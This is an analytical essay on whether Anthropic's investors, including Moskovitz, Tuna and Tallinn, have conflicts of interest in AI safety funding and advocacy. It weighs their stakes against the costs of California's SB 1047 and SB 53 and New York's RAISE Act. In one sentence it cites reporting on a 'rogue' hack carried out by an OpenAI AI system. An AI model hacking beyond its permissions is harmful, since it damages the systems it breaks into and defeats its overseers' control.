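The couple gave up a great deal by not keeping their Anthropic shares, which might have doubled their wealth by the listing. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* used Forbes's estimate of the Anthropic co-founders' holdings to value the co-founders' charitable pledges at $37.8 billion, which it described as nearly four times Moskovitz's estimated wealth. That puts his fortune at around $10 billion. The Anthropic stake was perhaps a twentieth of it in early 2025.

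The transfer matters even though Moskovitz and Tuna had signed the Giving Pledge. No court will enforce the pledge, but a donor who has made an outright gift to a charity cannot lawfully take the money back for private use.

If Good Ventures holds the shares, much of any gain will go to people unconnected to AI. The foundation provided $203.4 million for international development in 2024, according to the OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles*. That is roughly half of the $377 million in charitable spending on its return for the year to June 2024, though the two periods overlap only partly. The later return includes $9.4 million for mosquito nets in Nigeria, $2.5 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, and two grants to RAND totalling $4.5 million. Under the 5% rule, Anthropic shares worth $10 billion would oblige the foundation to give away about $500 million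 more each year, which exceeds its total charitable spending in the year to June 2024.

Critics answer that the couple would still decide where the money went, so a higher share price would still add to their influence. Tuna and Moskovitz are two of the three Good Ventures directors listed by ProPublica. The foundation has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and works closely with Coefficient Giving, which the couple co-founded.

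OpenAI has faced the same objection on a far larger scale. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* describes a foundation whose wealth is mostly a 26% stake in OpenAI's business. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition that monitors the company, asked whether this was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk." The comparison is unfair to Moskovitz in one respect, because he doesn't run Anthropic, but in both cases a nonprofit's ownership of the shares leaves open who controls the nonprofit.

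Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, goes further and has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests." Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, reported the accusation. A pause would be very bad for Anthropic's revenue, so the refusal fits her theory, but it fits other explanations just as well. A grantmaker might think a pause is unachievable or dislike the group's tactics. Her case would be stronger if Coefficient Giving had consistently turned down groups whose proposals threatened Anthropic while funding otherwise similar groups whose proposals did not.

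The transfer makes it very hard to accuse Moskovitz and Tuna of greed, but it does much less to reduce the risk of bias. It removed the motive of private profit and left the motive of a larger charitable budget, which may influence a conscientious person more. Someone who would be ashamed to favour a weak rule to buy a bigger house might feel no shame about favouring it to buy mosquito nets, and might not even notice doing so. On the other hand, a donor who believes that AI could kill everyone has an obvious reason not to trade safety for a bigger budget, and Moskovitz was funding work on that danger, including the early grant to OpenAI, before he had any Anthropic shares to protect.

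### Selling, trusts and stepping back

Selling the shares would have removed that risk most completely. Investors in a private company cannot always sell when they like, but FTX's bankruptcy estate had found buyers for a bigger block of Anthropic shares in 2024. The objection to selling is that a sale in early 2025 would have raised about $500 million for shares that may have been worth $10 billion at the listing. The difference would cover about 25 years of Good Ventures' charitable spending at its 2024 rate.

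Nobody knew that in early 2025. Moskovitz had seen Meta's shares lose 64% in 2022, and a foundation that depends on one company can lose its budget quickly. Other large foundations do sell their shares. The Gates Foundation Trust sold its last Microsoft shares, worth around $3 billion, in early 2026, according to a news brief published with The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster* (2026).

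A sale would also have passed the shares to somebody who might care less about safety. This would be a strong reason to keep them if they gave the couple real power over Anthropic, but a stake below 1% and a past seat without a vote suggest that the couple had little.

Now that the stock trades publicly, the nonprofit could sell its shares in stages on fixed dates published in advance, which would prevent it from timing sales around legislation. It may have to wait, however. Pollard reported that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and early investors often accept similar restrictions.

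Putting a single large holding in a blind trust reduces the owner's conflict of interest only if the trustee sells it. The trustee manages the assets without telling the owner what the trust holds, but an owner who put in Anthropic shares knows they are there until the trustee sells them. Under American ethics rules for federal officials, an official who sets up a blind trust still has a conflict over each original asset until the trustee disposes of it.

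The couple could do more to answer the charge by giving the shares to a charity whose board they do not appoint, or by letting an outside trustee decide when to sell and which causes receive the proceeds. Either step would remove the power that critics object to, and charities would still benefit if the shares rose in value. But the couple would lose their say over an enormous sum, which might then go to causes they consider useless. If they picked a trustee who shared their views, critics would reasonably question whether anything had changed.

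They could instead keep the shares in the nonprofit and leave grants on AI policy to other donors. Good Ventures could go on funding malaria work, vaccines and perhaps technical research on AI, while people with no stake in any AI company paid for the groups that draft and promote laws. This would address the conflict directly, because people with an interest in Anthropic would no longer decide which policy groups to fund. But there may not be enough other donors. Coefficient Giving wrote in October 2025, as Transformer reported, that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding," and it asked others to come in and correct its blind spots. If Good Ventures withdrew abruptly, some groups would close and others would turn to the next-largest source of money, which is likely to be Anthropic's own employees.

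A gradual withdrawal would avoid the worst of this. Coefficient Giving now runs funds that several donors can join, so it could limit Good Ventures' share of the money for policy groups and lower that limit as other donors joined. So far, though, its success with outside donors has been in a different area, global health and wellbeing, for which it told Transformer it had raised more than $300 million.

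All of these arrangements sacrifice money or control, but naming the nonprofit would sacrifice very little of either. A legislator who hears from a safety group can look up whether Good Ventures funds it, but cannot tell from that whether the group's budget rises with Anthropic's share price. As long as the couple decline to say where the shares went, people will rely on Bass's version, whether or not it is right.

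## Jaan Tallinn's Anthropic shares and his call to stop AI training

Jaan Tallinn led the funding round in which Moskovitz bought his Anthropic shares. Moskovitz and Tuna have since given their shares to a nonprofit, but published estimates of Tallinn's wealth still include his stake. In December 2026, Tallinn called for a halt to the training of new AI models, a more drastic step than most AI safety groups have proposed. If a halt raised Anthropic's value, he would be among those who profited.

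### An investor who was already worried

Tallinn made his first fortune from the sale of Skype in 2009. In March of that year he spent four hours in an airport restaurant with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a leading voice on the danger of AI. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, which draws on a 2023 interview with Tallinn, reports that he had been a sceptic until then. By 2011 he put the chance that an AI disaster would wipe out humanity at 10% or more, according to *WSJ о Яне Таллинне* (2026) in the Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости.

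He later invested in the companies whose work he feared. He was an early backer of the London laboratory DeepMind and sat on its board. Google bought it in 2014. He also became a major donor. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, and he joined the board of the Center for AI Safety, according to SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN*, his biography for a 2023 conference in Singapore.

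His fear of AI therefore predates Anthropic by about ten years, so he cannot have taken it up to promote the company. The shares may still have influenced which remedies he favours.

### No directorship at Anthropic

Secondary accounts differ on whether Tallinn has held a position at Anthropic as well as shares. More direct sources suggest that he was never a director. Anthropic named him in 2021 as the lead investor and mentioned no other role. The Singapore biography lists his former directorship at DeepMind but no position at Anthropic. Tallinn told Semafor that he had wanted someone he trusted on the board instead of taking a seat himself. He could still have been a non-voting board observer, as Moskovitz was, because such sources could easily omit that role.

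Tallinn argued for Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had earlier run Yudkowsky's institute and who did join Anthropic's board. Tallinn called him "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about". Muehlhauser left the board in 2024 to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy, which ended whatever influence Tallinn had through that seat. At the same time, Anthropic announced that Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent, had joined the board, and praised his experience of building large technology companies.

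The Singapore biography calls Tallinn "an active angel investor" but does not name Anthropic, although he had led the company's first large funding round two years earlier. The investment was public, and newspapers now mention it whenever they quote him. But an official who relied on the biography would have learned about his safety work and not about the shares.

### The stake and the giving

Forbes estimated in November 2026 that Tallinn had invested about $60 million in Anthropic and had given away more than $140 million in all. It valued his stake at $18.3 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17 a share, about 305 times what he had paid. The stake is about 188 million shares, or roughly 1% of the company.

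Estonian estimates of Tallinn's wealth are similar. On the morning of the listing, before trading began, Деловые ведомости's *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026) put it at €15.5 billion (about $17 billion), up from €10.3 billion a few months earlier. Most of it is in Anthropic, according to Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinnal on potentsiaal jõuda maailma 100 rikkaima sekka. 2027. aastal*, a radio programme by the compilers of Estonia's rich list. They thought he could have €25–30 billion in 2027, depending on the share price.

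Beside these sums his giving looks small:

$140 million ÷ $18.3 billion = 0.77%

A rise of less than 1% in Anthropic's share price increases Tallinn's wealth by more than he has given away in all his recorded donations. But he made most of those donations when he had far less money. Fortune (2020) cited an estimate of $900 million for his net worth in 2019, and his $140 million in recorded donations is about 16% of that. He has also given away more than twice what he invested in Anthropic.

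Forbes's figure of $140 million may be too low. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn makes many of his grants, distributed about $16 million in 2022 and $41 million in 2024, and he has said that about half of his philanthropy does not appear on its list. If all the listed money was his, he could have given about $114 million in those two years alone. But even if the true total were twice Forbes's figure, it would be only about 1.5% of the stake.

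On Thompson's test, which compares the financial interest with the person's means, this is a severe conflict of interest, and nobody can now dismiss the charge by saying that Tallinn has too little at stake. Rule A from the earlier example, which raised the company's value by 0.5%, would bring him about $92 million. A $20 million campaign that made a rule ten percentage points more likely to pass would pay for itself if the rule raised the share price by 1.1%. When Moskovitz's stake was worth $500 million, the same campaign would have paid for itself only if the rule raised the price by 40%.

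### "Money that doesn't care"

People often ask Tallinn why he invests in a technology he thinks could kill everyone. He told Semafor that he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". Well-known AI founders can find investors easily, so refusing to invest would not stop them. If a worried investor takes the place of an indifferent one, the company hears from someone who cares about safety, and the profits can pay for safety work. In a later online discussion, Tallinn described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He said Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute had followed similar policies.

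Tallinn said of the attempt to influence AI companies from inside, "Plan A failed." In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to pause for six months. Neither Anthropic nor the other laboratories Tallinn had funded signed it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic much more careful than its competitors and credited it with holding back its chatbot, Claude, while it dealt with safety concerns. But he was not sure that Anthropic, or anyone, should be building such systems. He had been ambivalent from the start, because a new safety-focused company was also "proliferation" and might speed up the race.

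Tallinn cannot use the displacement argument to claim both much influence over Anthropic and no responsibility for its growth. If the company could easily have replaced his money, he did little to speed up AI, but the founders also had little reason to listen to him. He would have had some influence if he offered something that other investors could not, but then he would also bear some responsibility for the company's growth.

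Tallinn says that Anthropic would have raised as much money without him, perhaps at a better valuation. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) lends this some support by reporting that Dario Amodei was looking for investors in early 2021 and approached Tallinn among others, though Semafor reports that Tallinn contacted Amodei first. But Tallinn's money may have been harder to replace than he suggests. He believes that the founders did not want venture capitalists' profit motive shaping their early strategy, and he accepts that safety-minded backers may have helped the company recruit its first staff. A critic in the online discussion also argued that Anthropic depended on the goodwill of people worried about AI, who might have withheld it if Tallinn and Moskovitz had refused to invest.

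The argument about proceeds is stronger. Even if his money made no difference to Anthropic, it matters who owns the shares now. If an ordinary venture fund had bought them, its clients would have the $18.3 billion, and few of them would spend it on AI safety. Tallinn adds that safety work needs money most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares are likely to rise most. A town that fears floods might buy shares in a pump manufacturer for the same reason. The comparison fails if the investment itself makes the flood more likely, and Tallinn's critics and supporters disagree about whether his did.

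His plan also depends on selling his shares in time. While Anthropic was private, he found it hard to turn them into grants, and he admitted that his policy works poorly if dangerous AI arrives soon. He now thinks it may arrive within a few years. The listing should make selling easier, though he too may have to wait until 2027.

A private foundation with $18.3 billion of investments would have to pay out about $915 million a year, more than six times the total that Forbes credits Tallinn with giving. He has no such obligation, but readers can judge whether the proceeds go to safety by comparing his grants over the next few years with that $915 million.

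### Deciding on behalf of everyone who reasons alike

In the same discussion, Tallinn conceded that the criticism of his investing is fair under functional decision theory. Under that theory, people judge a choice by comparing what would happen if everyone who reasons the same way chose one option or the other. Most people instead judge a choice by what it causes, and by that standard, turning Anthropic down achieves nothing if another investor steps in.

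Suppose twenty worried investors each put $6 million into a new AI company, reasoning that somebody else would supply the money anyway. The company raises $120 million. If all twenty had refused, the founders would have had to find the whole sum elsewhere and might have started later or smaller. The investors' shared reasoning made a difference even though no single investor's choice did. Tallinn uses the term loosely to mean the habit of choosing a policy for everyone in a similar position.

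Tallinn made this concession in reply to Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had declined an opportunity to invest in Anthropic. Dai answered that he had not relied on functional decision theory and was unsure how to apply it in practice. Because people differ in their ethics, their beliefs about AI and their tolerance for risk, he suspects that very few other people's decisions depend on the same reasoning as one's own. In the example, the other nineteen investors might all invest whatever the twentieth concluded. Another participant argued that the theory could link a person's choice only to the choices of others who also follow it. Someone else thought a looser version, allowing for partial similarity between people, could support the common intuition. They did not settle the question, and Tallinn's concession depends on the theory.

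Dai chose not to invest because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or take part in something he thought increased the danger. He also wanted to avoid a conflict of interest, since owning shares might bias his thoughts and statements towards the company.

Tallinn replied that the risk of signalling approval had made him hesitate too, and that he had discussed the investment with Yudkowsky around that time. He had imagined a world in which he declined to invest and did not find it obviously better. This at least partly answers the worry about endorsement, but not the worry about bias, because the shares could affect his judgment even if another investor would have bought them.

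### Would a moratorium raise the share price?

Tallinn told the BBC in early December that he expected "extinction in the next few years" unless humans kept AI under control (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). He argued that AI's abilities were growing exponentially because AI was helping to build more AI, and said, "That process needs to stop." Under his proposal, developers would stop training new models, but people could keep using existing ones. According to Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026), they would meanwhile prepare to take the next steps more cautiously. The BBC noted that some people dismiss the industry's calls for rules as a way for the biggest developers to protect their lead.

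The case for that suspicion is easy to make. Stigler's airlines profited from a regulator that admitted no new trunk carriers, and a ban on training would keep out new AI developers just as completely. Companies with good models could keep selling them, and nobody could overtake Anthropic by training a better one. Anthropic would also save the cost of training. The exemption for existing models is the kind of detail Yandle advised people to watch, because it protects the products that established companies sell.

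But investors value Anthropic largely for what they expect it to sell, and much of that depends on models it has not yet trained. Its strongest competitors would also keep their existing models, and if none of the companies could improve their products, they might compete mainly on price. A moratorium that covered only some countries would also let developers elsewhere catch up.

A rough calculation shows how much the freeze would have to help. Let *s* be the share of Anthropic's value that comes from future models, after the cost of training them, and let *d* be the fraction of that share that the moratorium destroys. For shareholders to break even, the value of the existing business must rise by

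*s* × *d* ÷ (1 − *s*)

A permanent halt destroys all the value of future models, so *d* is 1. A two-year delay destroys about 17% of that value if investors discount future profits by 10% a year.

| Share of value from future models | Rise needed after a permanent halt | Rise needed after a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 4% |
| 40% | 67% | 12% |
| 60% | 150% | 26% |
| 80% | 400% | 69% |

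For a company as young as Anthropic, the lower rows seem more realistic. If future models account for 60% of Anthropic's value and a permanent halt makes the existing business worth 50% more, the company would still lose 40% of its value, and Tallinn would lose about $7.3 billion.

The effect of a short pause on Anthropic is harder to judge. The company would lose little from a two-year delay, and it might gain overall if the pause kept out enough new competitors. A permanent pause would very probably hurt it, and a pause that lasts until people are ready to proceed more carefully could become permanent. Investors who feared that would immediately value the shares lower.

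Tallinn's earlier proposal supports the accusation better. In 2023 he told Semafor that the best thing governments could do was cap the computing power used to train new models. Such a cap favours companies that need less computation to train equally capable models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, as Dina also reported. A cap at that level would have allowed those models but stopped any competitor that needed more computation to match them.

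Between 2023 and 2026, as his stake grew enormously, Tallinn moved from supporting a rule that might have helped Anthropic to supporting one that would probably cost it a great deal. If his shares had determined his views, he would have moved the other way. His position also differed from the company's. Amodei has proposed slowing development, a milder request than stopping it, and Kaplan had just argued against limiting only pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training adds other skills. Kaplan warned that such a limit could push laboratories towards later training methods that may be riskier.

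Tallinn also told the BBC that the Trump administration had taken a step in the right direction when it blocked the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. That decision put no equivalent burden on Anthropic's competitors, so it could hardly benefit Anthropic's shareholders by raising rivals' costs. Any publicity the ban gave to the model's power is worth little while Anthropic cannot sell the model.

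Some of the measures that Tallinn has funded deserve more suspicion than the moratorium. His list of funding priorities included certification of data centres, speed limits on AI development and a global off-switch. In the online discussion, the critic who had questioned his investment called these measures too soft and too complicated, and argued that large laboratories could go along with the procedures and undermine them later. If that is right, the measures would do little to restrict Anthropic while making it look responsible. Tallinn agreed that the list, then more than a year old, badly needed updating.

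His call for a moratorium is also weaker evidence of sincerity than it first appears, because making it risked little of his money. He told the BBC that no government had yet grasped what was about to happen, so he can hardly have expected one to ban training soon, and the interview was unlikely to move the share price much. Selling a large part of his stake to fund a campaign for a halt would be much better evidence, and would also reduce his financial interest in the outcome.

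## The California and New York AI safety bills: who would bear the costs

Tallinn's moratorium has no legal text, so people can only guess how it would affect Anthropic. The bills behind many of the accusations are easier to judge. Legislatures passed three of them: California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024; its successor, SB 53; and New York's RAISE Act. All three apply only to companies that train very large models. Anthropic has trained such models, but almost none of the startups that the bills' critics want to protect have.

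### What the bills require

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both California bills. The final text of the first, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered companies that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning (further training) another developer's covered model. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. They would also have had to get an outside audit every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

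The penalties rose with the size of the model. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) put the maximum at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Critics had said the bill would crush startups, but Newsom objected in his veto message that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

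A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish information. It keeps the compute threshold at 10^26 operations and replaces the cost test with a revenue test. According to the California Department of Technology, which reviews the definitions every year, a "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. That figure includes affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory owned by a giant company meets the revenue test.

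California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, update it every year and follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill sets no particular safety standard and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage those risks.

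New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same two-part test as SB 1047, 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments brought it close to SB 53. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90% (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

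| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Cost threshold | $100 million; $10 million for fine-tuning | None | None |
| Revenue threshold | None | $500 million for the heavier duties | $500 million for the heavier duties |
| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, reasonable care, annual audit, incident reports | Published risk plan, report on each new model, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Published risk plan, filings with the state, incident reports |
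| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

### What Anthropic asked for

In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic told the California Assembly that it would support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. Most of its requests would have weakened the bill. It wanted the state to punish developers mainly after a catastrophe, and to act earlier only in narrow cases such as false statements about safety. It also asked legislators to scrap a proposed state agency for frontier models, narrow the whistleblower rules and drop a requirement that cloud companies check who was buying very large amounts of computing power.

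The Assembly dropped the agency and limited the state's power to sue before any harm occurred, but kept the audits and the customer checks. On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was "not certain of this". OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it, and it would have covered his company xAI.

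Three of the largest developers fought SB 1047, which they would hardly have done if it had protected them from newcomers, as Stigler's theory would predict. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement against everyone, which a company that wanted to burden its rivals would have had little reason to do. But its letters are consistent with another self-interested motive, because Anthropic already had its own safety protocol and the law it described would have required little more than that.

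Anthropic endorsed SB 53 without such conditions on 8 September 2025. By then the bill was considerably milder. In July it still included independent audits from 2030, according to the same Assembly committee's analysis that month. Legislators removed the audits before the final vote and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

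When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the law would require what Anthropic and many other leading developers already did. It argued that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety work. It also warned that the compute threshold might miss some powerful models.

Anthropic was less supportive of New York's bill. Co-founder Jack Clark said in June 2025 that the company had no official position but he found the bill too broad. He worried that multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical breaches could hurt smaller companies. The bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, replied that he had designed it not to apply to smaller companies. When Hochul signed the bill, Anthropic welcomed it and called on Congress to act.

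On all three bills, Anthropic preferred a lighter law than the one first proposed, much as Olney accepted a mild railway commission. If the company hoped SB 53 would head off stricter rules, that has not worked so far. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for mandatory outside testing, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap AI systems' work on their own successors.

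### What a company of Anthropic's size pays

Few estimates of the cost of complying have been published, so this calculation uses a deliberately high guess. If Anthropic employed 100 extra people to comply with SB 53 and the RAISE Act, at $500,000 each, it would spend $50 million a year. If that expense lasted forever and investors discounted future costs by 10% a year, it would reduce the company's value by $500 million, or 0.03% of the $1.5 trillion at which it listed.

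Under the gain formula, Tallinn's 1% stake would lose about $5 million, and the nonprofit that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's shares would lose a little over $3 million. The investors would gain overall only if the laws brought Anthropic more than $500 million worth of business from its rivals.

It is hard to see where that business would come from. In Salop and Scheffman's model, a company gains when its rivals' costs rise on each extra unit they sell, but writing a risk plan costs about the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A fixed cost like this raises prices only if it drives a competitor out of the market or keeps one from entering. The Dodd-Frank Act did that to small banks, but SB 53 exempts firms small enough to be driven out. OpenAI, Google and Meta have to comply, and they can easily afford to.

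Anthropic could plausibly gain from the law if it would spend the $50 million on safety anyway, because the law would add almost nothing to its costs but make a careless competitor start spending. Anthropic made a public version of this argument in its endorsement. But an extra $50 million a year would hardly change the prices of a rival as large as Meta, so the gain from SB 53 as written is probably tiny. A law that required months of testing before each release could help Anthropic much more, because an unprepared rival could lose a lot of business while it waited.

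SB 1047 could have cost investors more. Anthropic was worth about $18 billion in early 2024, so spending $20 million a year on audits and other compliance would have reduced its value by about 1%, not counting fines or lawsuits. To offset that loss, the bill would have had to hurt Anthropic's competitors noticeably more than it hurt Anthropic.

### What a startup pays

A startup that has never trained a model using more than 10^26 operations has no obligations under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, whatever its revenue. The great majority of AI startups are in this group, since they build products on other companies' models.

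Reaching the threshold of 10^26 training operations would cost roughly $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2024 and 2025, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 training operations a second in practice, so the training would take about 70 million chip-hours. SB 53's supporters told legislators that the companies it covers spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature.

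A few startups have raised enough money to train a frontier model before earning much revenue. Like every frontier developer, they must publish information about each new model, including its release date, the languages it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on those uses (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). They must also report critical safety incidents. They don't have to publish a risk plan, and SB 53's civil penalties apply only to the large developers.

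New York's change from a cost test to a revenue test helped some of Anthropic's potential rivals. Under the original bill, a laboratory that had raised $2 billion and sold nothing would have faced the full set of duties once it spent $100 million on training. It now has only the lighter duties until its annual revenue reaches $500 million. Anthropic does not qualify for the lighter duties because its annualised revenue had passed $5 billion by August 2025.

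### The December 2026 statement on computing power

Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 training operations. He was discussing how developers might pace their progress, not who falls under state law. But 10^26 is also the compute threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so a reader might conclude that Anthropic had endorsed laws that do not apply to it.

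A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold, so it can be covered even if most of its models fall below it. Anthropic published a compliance plan for SB 53 in December 2025, so it evidently considers itself covered.

SB 53 counts the computing power used for the original training run and for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers). Anthropic's figure also includes this later training, according to a clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10^26 operations. This is an inference, because the company did not say which models were above that threshold.

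The statement does matter for duties that apply to individual models. SB 53 requires a report when a developer releases a new frontier model, so it may not require one for a Claude model below the threshold. This would spare Anthropic little work, because it already publishes long reports on its models. A competitor that needs 2 × 10^26 operations to build an equally capable model would have to publish a report, which gives Anthropic a slight advantage. But Anthropic warned in 2025 that a compute threshold could miss powerful models, which a company trying to protect that advantage would not have done.

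The statement also weakens the claim that these laws shut out newcomers. If Anthropic can train leading models with fewer than 10^26 operations, an efficient startup might eventually do the same and have no obligations under either law. But legislators who notice this may lower the threshold.

### How small firms could still be hurt

Small firms would probably bear some costs indirectly, for instance if large developers passed on their own costs. If Anthropic had recovered all of the hypothetical $50 million from its customers in 2025, when its annualised revenue was about $5 billion, prices would have risen by 1%. A startup spending $1 million a year on Claude would have paid $10,000 more. By late 2026 the same cost would have added far less to each bill, because the company had grown. Competition would probably also have stopped Anthropic from passing on the full amount.

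The effect on open-weight models could have been larger. Developers such as Meta have released models that anyone can download and modify, and many startups depend on them because they are free. SB 1047 would have required the original developer to take reasonable care over modified copies, unless somebody else had spent more than $10 million fine-tuning them. A cautious developer might have stopped releasing its largest models. Startups would then have had to buy access from companies such as Anthropic, which does not release Claude's weights.

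The theory of raising rivals' costs fits well here, and Andreessen and the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li were among those who warned that SB 1047 would stifle innovation. But the open-weight models of the time were mostly below the bill's compute threshold. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations for the largest Llama model it released in July 2024, well under half the amount that SB 1047 covered. The objection was about the next generation of models. It is much weaker against SB 53, which lets developers release whatever they like as long as they publish a risk plan and follow it.

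Many critics expect the thresholds to cover smaller developers over time, even without a new law, because computing is getting cheaper. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year, training a model with 10^26 operations would cost about $24 million after five years instead of $140 million. SB 1047's cost test would have excluded such a model, but SB 53 has no cost test. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) therefore says that SB 53 could come to cover more developers. The annual review is meant to address this, but the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the legislature has to pass. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, describes SB 53 as a better start than SB 1047 but says that much depends on whether California keeps updating its definition of "frontier".

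Legislators may also choose to cover more companies. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to a hack by OpenAI's AI, and that Wiener considers the gap a mistake. Newsom's November recommendations include baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, this would include startups that have never trained a large model. Anyone worried about small firms has more reason for alarm here than in SB 53, although the recommendations are not yet law and legislators could still exempt small firms.

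A company might also have to follow a different law in every state. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all cover transparency, safety plans and incident reports. A startup below every state's compute threshold has no duties under such laws, however many states pass them. It may need a lawyer to confirm that, and the cost would rise if states chose different thresholds. New York reduced the problem by copying California's definitions, but it also gave its financial regulator broad power to write further rules. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), the federal government has objected to this kind of legislation, and a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws.

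Critics can reasonably argue that AI regulation could one day burden small firms, but their case that SB 53 or the final RAISE Act already does so is weak. Early investors in Anthropic stand to gain almost nothing from either law as written.

### The groups behind the California bills

In California, an outside group can "sponsor" a bill, which usually means it proposed or helped draft the bill and then campaigns for it. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1047 lists three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The last two also sponsored SB 53, along with a newer group, the Secure AI Project.

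The best-documented link to Anthropic's investors is the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco whose lobbying arm is the Action Fund. Tallinn has sat on the Center's board. By July 2024 the Center had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, Sanjana Friedman reported in the online magazine Pirate Wires. The Center's grants are not the same as the Action Fund's budget, but the two organisations shared leaders and a cause. These grants are not evidence about the other sponsors, and extending the charge to them requires showing where their money came from.

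If Moskovitz had meant the $10 million as an investment in SB 1047, it would have been a poor one. He owned somewhere between 0.8% and 1% of Anthropic, which was worth about $18 billion, so the bill would have had to raise the company's value by 5% to 7% for him to get the money back. Open Philanthropy also made its main grants to the center in 2022 and 2023, before Wiener introduced the bill.

Disclosure was poor in the same way as with the congressional fellows. California's bill analyses name sponsors and supporters but not their donors.

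### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

The most direct accusation about SB 1047 concerned Gray Swan, a startup that sells tools for testing and securing AI models. Its co-founder Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher, runs the Center for AI Safety. Gray Swan launched publicly on 16 July 2024, and three days later Pirate Wires (2024) published Friedman's article, which argued that Hendrycks could have a significant conflict of interest. The center's lobbying arm had helped write the bill, which required audits, and Gray Swan seemed well placed to supply what the auditors would need.

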